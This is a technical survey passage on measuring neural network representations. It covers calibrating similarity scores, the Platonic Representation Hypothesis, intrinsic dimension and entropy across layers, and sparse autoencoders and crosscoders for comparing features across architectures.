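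Indirect evidence suggests that large activation values affect similarity scores in practice. Shi and colleagues compared the middle layers of BLOOMZ language models with those of vision models, subtracting the similarity expected by chance. When they first clipped the largest activation values, similarity rose with model size, with rank correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, similarity fell with model size, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. Clipping could have altered more than the outliers, but papers that report a trend should also report any preprocessing step that reverses it.

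A single outlying input can also distort a similarity score. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), one extreme input drove neighbour overlap close to zero when the code ranked neighbours by dot product, as many implementations do. With Euclidean distance, the overlap stayed near 1.

### Calibration and error bounds

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with one procedure that works for any of these measures. They shuffle the pairing of inputs many times, recompute the score each time, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

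$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the observed score and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible one. If the researcher reports the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle must also go through all the layer pairs and keep the best. On independent random data with widths from 128 to 2,048 and between 128 and 4,096 inputs, raw scores drifted upwards with the ratio of width to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero.

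Shuffling shows what unrelated layers would score, but it doesn't say how far an estimate may be from the value that unlimited data would give. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, address that problem for a relative of CKA. They prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. Their centered kernel distance (CKD) has one for its square. If $\bar k$ and $\bar h$ are the centred similarity functions of the two systems,

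$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \langle \bar k,\bar k\rangle + \langle \bar h,\bar h\rangle - 2\langle \bar k,\bar h\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote the average product over pairs of inputs. The estimator avoids bias by skipping every term that compares an input or a neuron with itself. With $M$ inputs, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ sampled neurons, and $\epsilon = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y$, its variance is below

$$C\,(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2).$$

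The value of $\epsilon$ does not depend on the complexity of the inputs, so comparing two systems on natural images need not take vastly more data than comparing them on simple patterns. Extra neurons can tighten the bound much more than extra inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, $\epsilon$ is 0.021. Ten times as many neurons would lower it to 0.003, but ten times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.0201.

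Xiong and colleagues checked the theory on random networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 input dimensions, on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs, and on recordings from three visual areas in two macaques. In the trained networks, error shrank at a similar rate on ImageNet pictures and on pictures from a different collection. One drawback of the distance is that, unlike CKA, it changes when all the activations of one layer are doubled. They chose the distance because its error is tractable, and do not recommend it over other measures.

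### Do capable models converge on the same representation?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. For their main evidence, they ran 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia through vision models and the pictures' captions through language models. Neighbour overlap between the vision and language models rose with the language model's performance.

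Gröger and colleagues repeated this test on 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of activations onto the other. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' activations seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

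Shi and colleagues dispute the negative half of that result, because calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. Suppose one layer pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another has a chance level of 0.30. The best observed score is 0.50 and the best shuffled score is about 0.30, which gives a calibrated score of 0.29. In a larger model, the first pair's score rises to 0.55, but the other pair's chance level rises to 0.45. The calibrated score falls to 0.18, even though the layers in the first pair are more similar than before.

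They found this pattern in real models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with vision models.

| Language models | Parameters | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

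With the layers fixed in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a significant trend in either direction. Whether models converge in their overall geometry is therefore still open.

The positive finding is also limited, because neighbour overlap on 1,024 pictures is a coarse test. In so small a collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept $k$ at 10 and enlarged the collection to 15 million, and overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap stayed stable only when $k$ grew in proportion to the collection. The paper also found that the increase in overlap with stronger language models levels off for recent models. It concludes that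 image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

With $k$ fixed, a larger collection makes the test stricter, so some decline is expected, but representations that agreed in detail would still pass. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection of photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Overlap barely declined between identical language models trained from different random starting weights, and the decline for pairs of vision models was in between. These results support Koepke and colleagues' interpretation.

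In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement beyond close neighbours. At each layer, they linked all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the connected network with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with model size after calibration, which they take as evidence of shared global structure. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a spanning tree always contains each input's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The number of remaining shared links exceeded chance in almost every pair of models but showed no clear trend with size.

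The trend weakened, for both spanning trees and neighbours, when shared links also had to match in length. This fits the finding that models agree on neighbours but not on distances. One possible reason is that different training objectives stretch the same distances by different increasing functions, which Shi and colleagues prove can happen in a small idealised model. In real vision and language models, however, such a function explained almost none of the disagreement that remained after a simple linear rescaling.

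A similarity score can remain high after calibration because the models have similar architectures, even before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones. Shuffling the inputs does not correct for this effect, but a comparison with untrained copies would.

Models can also resemble each other because they all fail. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On familiar kinds of material, models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model. On kinds of structure far from their training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto representations that held little information, and they became more alike by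 measures of overall geometry.

Theory gives some reason to expect real convergence. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) studies pairs of networks that solve the same hard task with no spare neurons. If a linear map relates two such networks at two adjacent layers, their individual neurons must match at the earlier layer, and agreement at the last layer implies agreement at the layers before it. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of spare neurons grows. If a task requires 100 neurons at a layer and the layer has 4,000, the theorem guarantees that only 2.5% of them match. Foundation models are probably closer to this case than to having no spare neurons.

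### The steps between input and output in vision models

Comparing two models layer by layer can show whether they reach similar representations by similar steps, which a single best score can't. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work with CKA found that convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in their early layers and converge in later ones.

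*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compares the layer activations of four vision models on 10,000 images. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer, were both trained to classify labelled images. The other two are also transformers: DINOv2 was trained without labels, and iGPT was trained to predict the next pixel. The paper measures similarity by information imbalance, which is 0 when an image's nearest neighbours at one layer are also its nearest at another, and 1 when the neighbours at the two layers are unrelated.

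Layers at the same relative depth tended to be the most similar. iGPT was the exception, as its layers all resembled one another (an imbalance of at most 0.15) and were closest to the early layers of the other models. The last layers of DINOv2 were the hardest to predict from other models, with imbalances from 0.4 to 0.92.

Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture to see what the layers had in common. In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of these groups with it, compared with 15% by chance. In later layers the share dropped for ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high for DINOv2 and iGPT. The training objective explains this difference better than the architecture, because ViT is a transformer like DINOv2 and iGPT but lost the low-level information, as ConvNeXt did. A model that predicts pixels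 has to keep details, such as the colour of the grass, that a classifier can discard once it has recognised the dog.

Architecture seems to matter more for how smoothly the representation changes between layers. Information imbalance fluctuated from one ConvNeXt layer to the next with a standard deviation of at least 0.1, compared with less than 0.05 in the three transformers. Convolution is a likely cause, since ViT had the same objective and a similar size, but it can't be the only one. Two ConvNeXt models trained with other objectives changed more smoothly, though still less smoothly than most of the transformers.

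Mahaut and Baroni also trained probes to recognise individual classes at each layer. On ConvNeXt, the accuracy for some classes jumped between 50% and 100% from layer to layer, and different classes peaked at different layers. They tested on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images, only about five per class, so some of the jumps must be due to chance. Probably not all of them are, since the same test gave much smoother curves for ViT and iGPT.

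## Measuring the dimension and information content of each layer

Similarity scores show which layers are alike, but not how much information any one layer holds. The obvious measure of that is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For an input $X$ and a layer's activation $T$,

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the activation before the input is known, and $H(T \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference, the mutual information, is almost useless for an ordinary network, even though it assumes nothing about the architecture and stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated or stretched.

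### Why mutual information fails

An ordinary network always produces the same activation from the same input, so the mutual information between input and activation is the entropy of the activation. For inputs that vary continuously, this entropy is infinite, because it takes infinitely many bits to specify a real number exactly. For a finite list of inputs, it is usually the same at every layer, because each input almost always produces a different activation. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the entropy is then 12 bits at every layer, whether or not the network has learned anything. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that both results hold when the neurons apply a function that always increases, such as tanh.

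Rounding the activations gives a finite estimate of information that can change. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small tanh networks on 4,096 input patterns and sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins. Early in training, the layers gained information about the correct label. For most of the rest of training, they slowly lost information about the input. This fitted the information bottleneck theory, in which a good representation discards as much of the input as it can while keeping what predicts the label. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a random sample of the data, and believed it largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

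Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reran the experiment with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, and found that the compression disappeared from those layers. Tanh flattens out near −1 and 1, so as the weights grow during training, nearly every input lands in the first or last bin, and a neuron's binned information falls to about 1 bit. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks compressed even when trained without random sampling, and that others generalised well without compressing.

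The bin size is also arbitrary. Suppose a network computes $y = w_2 w_1 x$. Doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves the output unchanged, but the hidden value $w_1 x$ spreads over twice as many bins, which adds about one bit of measured information.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided having to choose bins by training networks with discrete values, which let them compute the mutual information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but whether the hidden layers did depended on the activation function. The original observation was therefore correct for the networks it described, but it does not hold for all deep networks.

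Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful in another way, by building a little random noise into every neuron of the network. Small amounts of noise did not harm accuracy on handwritten digits. Compression then tracked how tightly the activations of each class cluster together, and so did the older binned measure. But the number of samples their method needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer, which makes it wholly impractical for a layer with 4,096 coordinates. For one of their own experiments, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, and they used 4 million.

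Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, tried to trace mutual information from neuron to neuron, mostly in networks with a handful of neurons. In their own test, their scores for input features matched the raw mutual information worse than those of two rival methods, although they report the opposite. The test measures the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, and their method scored 1, the greatest possible distance.

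Researchers now mostly measure the geometry of a sample of activations instead. These measures work on large models, but they do not show how many bits of information the activations carry about the input.

### Three measures that work on large models

The intrinsic dimension of a layer is the number of independent directions in which its activations vary locally. Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire winds through all 4,096 coordinates. To estimate the dimension, a researcher records one activation per input, finds each point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and divides the second distance by the first. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, the ratio $\mu$ has the density

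$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{\mu^{d+1}}, \qquad \mu \ge 1.$$

The average of $\ln \mu$ is then $1/d$, so the estimate from $N$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

In one dimension, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, it is only about 7% farther.

The estimated dimension depends on the scale of measurement, because noise inflates it at very short distances and curvature distorts it at long ones. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the distances to the $k$th and $2k$th neighbours, with $k$ chosen so that the estimate is stable around it. The study covered five language models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, using the last token of 20-token passages from three collections of text. The dimension was only of the order of 10. It peaked between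 about layers 6 and 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT. The peak did not appear in untrained models, and shuffling the words kept the dimension low throughout, so the peak reflects something the models learned about language. Probes for syntax and meaning performed poorly before the peak and fairly well from the peak onwards.

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly the activations spread over directions. Put the activations in the rows of a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and divide each by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The entropy is

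$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

and $e^S$ is an effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1,

$$S = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The effective rank is $e^{0.80} \approx 2.2$, compared with 3 for equal shares. Some papers compute effective rank from singular values, the square roots of these eigenvalues, which gives 2.76 here. Ranks from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

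The rows can be the tokens of one prompt or the averages of many prompts, so the entropy measures variation either within a prompt or between prompts. Entropy also differs from intrinsic dimension because it measures spread along straight directions. The coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a very high effective rank.

Information imbalance, which Mahaut and Baroni used to compare vision models, asks whether neighbours in one space predict neighbours in another. For each of $N$ inputs, take its nearest neighbour in space $X$ and look up that neighbour's rank $r^Y$ in space $Y$, where 1 means the nearest. Then

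$$\Delta(X \to Y) = \frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r^Y_{i,\,\mathrm{nn}_X(i)},$$

where $\mathrm{nn}_X(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of input $i$ in $X$. On this scale from 0 (perfect prediction) to 1 (none), an average rank of 100 among 1,000 inputs gives 0.2.

Unlike CKA or neighbour overlap, this measure is asymmetric. Two towns that are close on a map must have similar latitudes, but two towns at the same latitude may be on different continents. For 1,000 points scattered evenly over a square, the imbalance is about 0.04 from the full position to one coordinate and a little over 0.5 in the other direction. A low imbalance from one space to another and a high one in reverse suggest that the first space contains most of the information in the second, and more.

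### The advantage of intermediate layers

The broadest study of how such measures change with depth is *Layer by Layer* by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025). They tested the transformers Pythia and Llama 3, the state-space model Mamba, and BERT, a transformer that uses the words on both sides of each token. They also tested LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted to produce embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). They used every layer's activations as embeddings on 32 tasks, including classifying and clustering texts, ranking search results and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

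In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, though the best of a few dozen layers will often beat the last by luck. The average over all 32 tasks is stronger evidence, and it also peaked around mid-depth, with an absolute improvement of 2 to 16% over the final layer. The advantage appeared in both Mamba and the transformers.

Skean and colleagues also computed seven measures at each layer. Three describe spread: the entropy of the tokens in a prompt, the entropy across prompts, and effective rank. Curvature is the average turning angle of the path from token to token. The other three, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, test whether a prompt's activation stays recognisable when random typing errors corrupt the prompt. All seven were strongly associated with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. But any two quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to correlate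 across the layers of one model, so these associations are weaker evidence than they appear. The best predictors were DiME, curvature and InfoNCE on Pythia, but LiDAR and the entropy across prompts on BERT.

The architectures differed most in the entropy within a prompt. In Pythia, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and recovered towards the end, and this dip deepened with training and model size. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Among vision transformers, the four that process the whole image at once (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE) became more accurate up to their final layers. AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, had an entropy dip in its middle layers, where its accuracy was highest.

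Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the earlier ones. Their Mamba result doesn't fit this well, because Mamba is also trained this way but compresses much less than Pythia. Mamba also had a good intermediate layer without a deep valley, so such a layer doesn't seem to require one.

### How one token can cause the entropy valley

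A more specific explanation comes from the massive activations that many transformers produce at a single position, usually the first. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one very long vector forces the entropy down. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest eigenvalue share satisfies

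$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

If the first activation in a 100-token prompt is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, then $p_1$ is at least 0.9999 and the effective rank is barely above 1. This holds even if the other 99 activations are all perpendicular to each other, in which case removing the first would raise the effective rank to 99.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy fell in the layers where the first token's activation grew, in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. To test whether this growth caused the fall in entropy, they deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B. The first token's activation then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' activations, and entropy stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Some other models build up the massive activation in several stages, and in those models the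 drop in entropy disappeared completely only when the researchers deleted every stage.

In Pythia-6.9B, intrinsic dimension peaks in layers that overlap with the valley in entropy. The two results are compatible because they describe different sets of tokens. Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of different passages, whereas entropy was measured across the tokens within one prompt, including the oversized first one. Low entropy within a prompt doesn't mean that the model has discarded what distinguishes one passage from another.

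Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless suggest that compression makes middle layers better embeddings, because tasks such as classification need only a few directions. Mamba gives some reason to doubt this, and so does a genomic model. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, a 2026 study of the DNA model Evo, reports that effective rank peaked at layers 9 and 10 and collapsed at layer 11, and it recommends layer 10, just before the compression. A more direct test would be to delete a language model's massive activation and then score its embeddings.

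### Where models represent meaning

Embedding benchmarks mix many kinds of information. To isolate meaning, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) used pairs of inputs that share meaning but little else. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, they ran sentences from novels and their translations through DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and measured how well the neighbours of the English sentences predicted those of the translations.

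The imbalance was lowest in the central layers for all six languages paired with English. Names that stay the same in translation may have made prediction easier, but they should have done so in the first layers too, where prediction was worse. Shuffling the pairs as a control raised the imbalance to 1 at every layer. Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had similar profiles but higher imbalances.

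In the middle layers of DeepSeek-V3, English and Italian representations predicted each other equally well. In the last quarter of the network, English representations predicted Italian ones better than the reverse, and the same held for most of the other languages. This may be because the middle layers represent meaning in much the same way for each language, while the late layers hold a richer representation of English, which dominates the training data.

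As in the similarity studies, averaging over tokens helped. The average of the last 20 tokens gave much better predictions than the last token alone, so information about meaning seems to be spread over many positions.

In vision models, the depth at which the imbalance was lowest depended on the training objective. Acevedo and colleagues compared pairs of different photographs from the same category, such as two accordions. In DINOv2, which learns to give altered versions of an image the same representation, the imbalance fell steadily to about 0.35 at the last layer. In iGPT, which predicts pixels, it reached its minimum of 0.65 at 42% of the depth and rose again to 0.85. Both models were most closely related to DeepSeek-V3's representations of image captions at about these depths. The iGPT result agrees with Skean and colleagues' finding on AIM, which also has to predict the details of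 an image at its output.

### Choosing several layers at once

If different layers hold different information, a classifier might do better with several of them than with the single best one. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, developed a method called LOES that chooses a small set using labelled examples. It fits a linear regression from each layer's activations to the labels and keeps the layer with the best score. It then removes from every other layer the part that the chosen layer can already predict, and fits the remainder to the errors that are left. Each further layer is the one with the lowest value of

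$$\mathrm{Loss}_\ell + \alpha\,(1 - \mathrm{Iso}_\ell) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Red}_\ell - \eta\,\mathrm{Tri}_\ell.$$

$\mathrm{Loss}$ is the error of the fit, $\mathrm{Iso}$ measures how evenly the layer's variance spreads over directions, $\mathrm{Red}$ measures overlap with the layers already chosen, and $\mathrm{Tri}$ grows as the class averages move apart. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ weight the terms. After three or four rounds, a linear classifier receives the chosen layers side by side.

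The table shows accuracy on two tasks that sort requests to a voice assistant by topic, using ModernBERT, a language model with 22 layers.

| Layers given to the classifier | MTOP (%) | MASSIVE Scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 78.07 | 62.84 |
| Last four | 79.23 | 63.35 |
| Four chosen by entropy | 91.91 | 74.55 |
| Four at random | 93.88 | 77.47 |
| All 22, with learned weights | 93.91 | 77.51 |
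| Four chosen by LOES | 94.48 | 78.51 |

Most of the gain comes from including layers well before the end, and comparatively little from choosing them carefully. Random choice is less reliable than this row suggests, since two or three random layers scored only about 89% on MTOP, but four random layers beat four chosen by entropy on both tasks. In a talk on *Layer by Layer*, Skean (2025) recommended prompt entropy for finding the best layers of autoregressive transformers. ModernBERT is not autoregressive, so the comparison doesn't refute that advice, but it suggests that entropy is a poor guide for models in general. The practical advantage of LOES is speed, since it took five seconds, while training a separate classifier on every layer to find the best four took 14 minutes for similar accuracy.

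Batra and colleagues report that the gains grow with depth. ModernBERT gained 17.7% on average relative to its last layer, compared with 2.5% for the 12-layer BERT-base. But the 24-layer BERT-large improved by only 5.8 points on average over seven tasks, compared with 10.6 for the shallower ModernBERT. Among the vision models, MAE had the largest relative gain, 44.3%, on a task on car models for which LOES picked the last three layers. Pretraining therefore seems to matter at least as much as depth. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and its last layer was a poor basis for classification.

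The layers that LOES chooses also give some indication of where information lies. In the speech model Wav2Vec 2.0, it picked layers 0 to 3 for detecting faked speech and layers 5 to 8 for recognising emotion. The latter choice raised emotion accuracy from 37.84% to 69.06%. This division is plausible, since traces of fakery are probably in fine acoustic detail. But when many sets of layers score almost equally well, as on MTOP, the particular layers chosen are weak evidence of where information lies.

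### Useful to a classifier or used by the model

A layer can be the best input for an outside classifier without being the layer where the model arrives at its answer. On multiple-choice science questions, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on each layer did best at 25 to 75% of the depth and worse after that. When they passed intermediate activations through each model's own readout, the larger models' answers hardly improved until 40 to 60% of the depth, then improved sharply towards the end. Next-token prediction also kept improving up to the last layer. The late layers therefore contribute to the model's predictions, even though scores on an embedding benchmark only decline across them.

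Another weakness of entropy is that it depends on how the directions are scaled, a problem similar to the one Saxe and colleagues found in binned information. For example, stretching the directions until shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become equal raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.10 nats, but the next layer's weights can undo the stretch so that no output changes. The same stretch can also change the information imbalance.

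Intrinsic dimension is more robust because stretching a wire or a sheet doesn't change its number of dimensions, although estimates from a finite sample may still shift. It counts every direction in which the activations vary, including any that later layers ignore, so finding out which directions affect the output requires changing the activations or skipping the layer.

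## Breaking activations into sparse features

Intrinsic dimension and entropy measure how many directions a layer uses but don't identify them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to identify the directions themselves, using large dictionaries. If this works on the spider prompt, one of the few active directions in the middle layers should represent spiders.

### From an activation to a short list

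An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each feature in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $w_i$ in those proportions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i w_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

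The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually holds the directions at length 1. Penalising the number of active features would be closer to the aim, but that number doesn't change when strengths change slightly, so it gives no useful gradient.

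The sparsity penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose an activation consists of one feature at strength $s$, which the SAE estimates as $z$. The loss $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = s - \lambda/2$, so the estimate is too low by $\lambda/2$, and the SAE misses the feature altogether if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to the average over a batch, so that complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones.

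The features in the dictionary have no names, so researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common, or ask a language model to do so.

An SAE needs only a large supply of vectors, so researchers can train one on any architecture, whether it uses attention, convolution or recurrence. But a vector isn't always the natural unit. In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer of the Qwen3.5 models, the state is a matrix, and each token adds an outer product $k_t v_t^\top$ to it. An ordinary SAE can treat that matrix as one vector of 16,384 numbers, but the features it finds generally won't be outer products, so they can't substitute for a single update.

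Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, restricted each feature to an outer product, which takes 256 numbers to specify. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, Young replaced single updates with the strongest matching feature. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this changed the model's output less than deleting the update did. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the replacement did no better than chance.

### Extending the dictionary across depth

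An SAE describes a layer's activations at one point. To describe the computation of a component, normally an MLP, researchers train a transcoder, which predicts the component's output from its input through a sparse set of features. A transcoder that takes only the current token as input can't fully reproduce attention or a recurrent layer, because their outputs also depend on earlier tokens.

A crosscoder learns one list of features for several layers at once:

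$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b\Bigr), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_\ell.$$

A crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction at every layer, so it can follow a concept whose direction changes across layers. A typical configuration, from *fmxcoders* (2026), covers eight middle layers with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active per token on average. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) distinguishes acausal crosscoders, which reconstruct the same layers they read, from causal ones, which predict later layers from earlier ones. An acausal crosscoder can show that a feature is present at layers 10 to 20, but not that layer 10 produced it.

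In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell'$ is

$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell\to\ell'}_{\text{dec}}\, z_\ell.$$

A feature that forms at layer 5 and matters at layer 20 then appears once, instead of reappearing in 15 separate dictionaries.

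| Method | Reads | Reconstructs | Component assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | one activation | the same activation | none |
| Crosscoder | activations from several layers or models | those activations, or later ones | none |
| Transcoder | a component's input | the component's output | usually an MLP |
| CLT | the residual stream at every layer | MLP outputs at the same and later layers | an MLP in every layer |

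A pure Mamba model has no separate MLPs, so a standard CLT has nothing to predict there.

### Whether Mamba and transformers learn the same features

If different architectures learn the same features, an explanation worked out on one could carry over to another. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for shared features in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models, then ran a million tokens of web text through them. They correlated each Pythia feature's strength with that of every Mamba feature across the tokens and kept the highest correlation.

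They made two further comparisons to find out how much of any mismatch was due to architecture.

| Pythia's features compared with | Mean of the best correlations |
|---|---|
| new SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the score by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. Retraining the SAEs alone explains most of the gap from a perfect match. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, whereas individual neurons showed almost no similarity. Features also matched at similar relative depths, with layer $\ell$ of Pythia's 12 usually matching a layer near $2\ell$ of Mamba's 24. RWKV, another recurrent architecture, showed the same pattern with slightly lower scores.

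The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a punctuation mark or a word ending. Both models use the same tokenizer and learned from the same text, so both have to tell these tokens apart. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues report that complexity also lowers the scores between two Pythia models. For each feature, they subtracted one model pair's score from the other's, and more than 60% of the differences were close to zero. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because its 24 layers offered twice as many candidates for the best match.

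Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report much stronger agreement, with 99.98% of Mamba's features "aligned" with a feature of Pythia-70M. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one does, and counted a score above 0.35 as aligned. But all 12,288 best scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41, so even aligned pairs disagreed on most of the tokens where either fired. The 99.98% is not evidence of agreement, because they took the cut-off from this observed range and had no chance baseline. Chance scores could be just as high, since a feature that fires on 38% of tokens scores 0.38 against any feature that is always on.

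Two models could also share features but use them differently. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that circuits (the parts of a model that carry out a particular task) in Mamba and transformers have an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23.

### One dictionary for several models

Matching two separately trained dictionaries combines the errors of both. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan et al., 2025) avoids this by training a single dictionary on three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with captions) and a ViT classifier. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same 6,144 features. At every training step, one model's encoder computes the feature values, and each decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from them.

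More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models, but not always on the same parts of the same images. On average, only 27 to 34% of a feature's firings in one model coincided with firings in both of the others. Features that fired in all three models at once more often also contributed more to the reconstruction (correlation 0.63). Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Some correlation was likely anyway, because both quantities increase with how often a feature fires.

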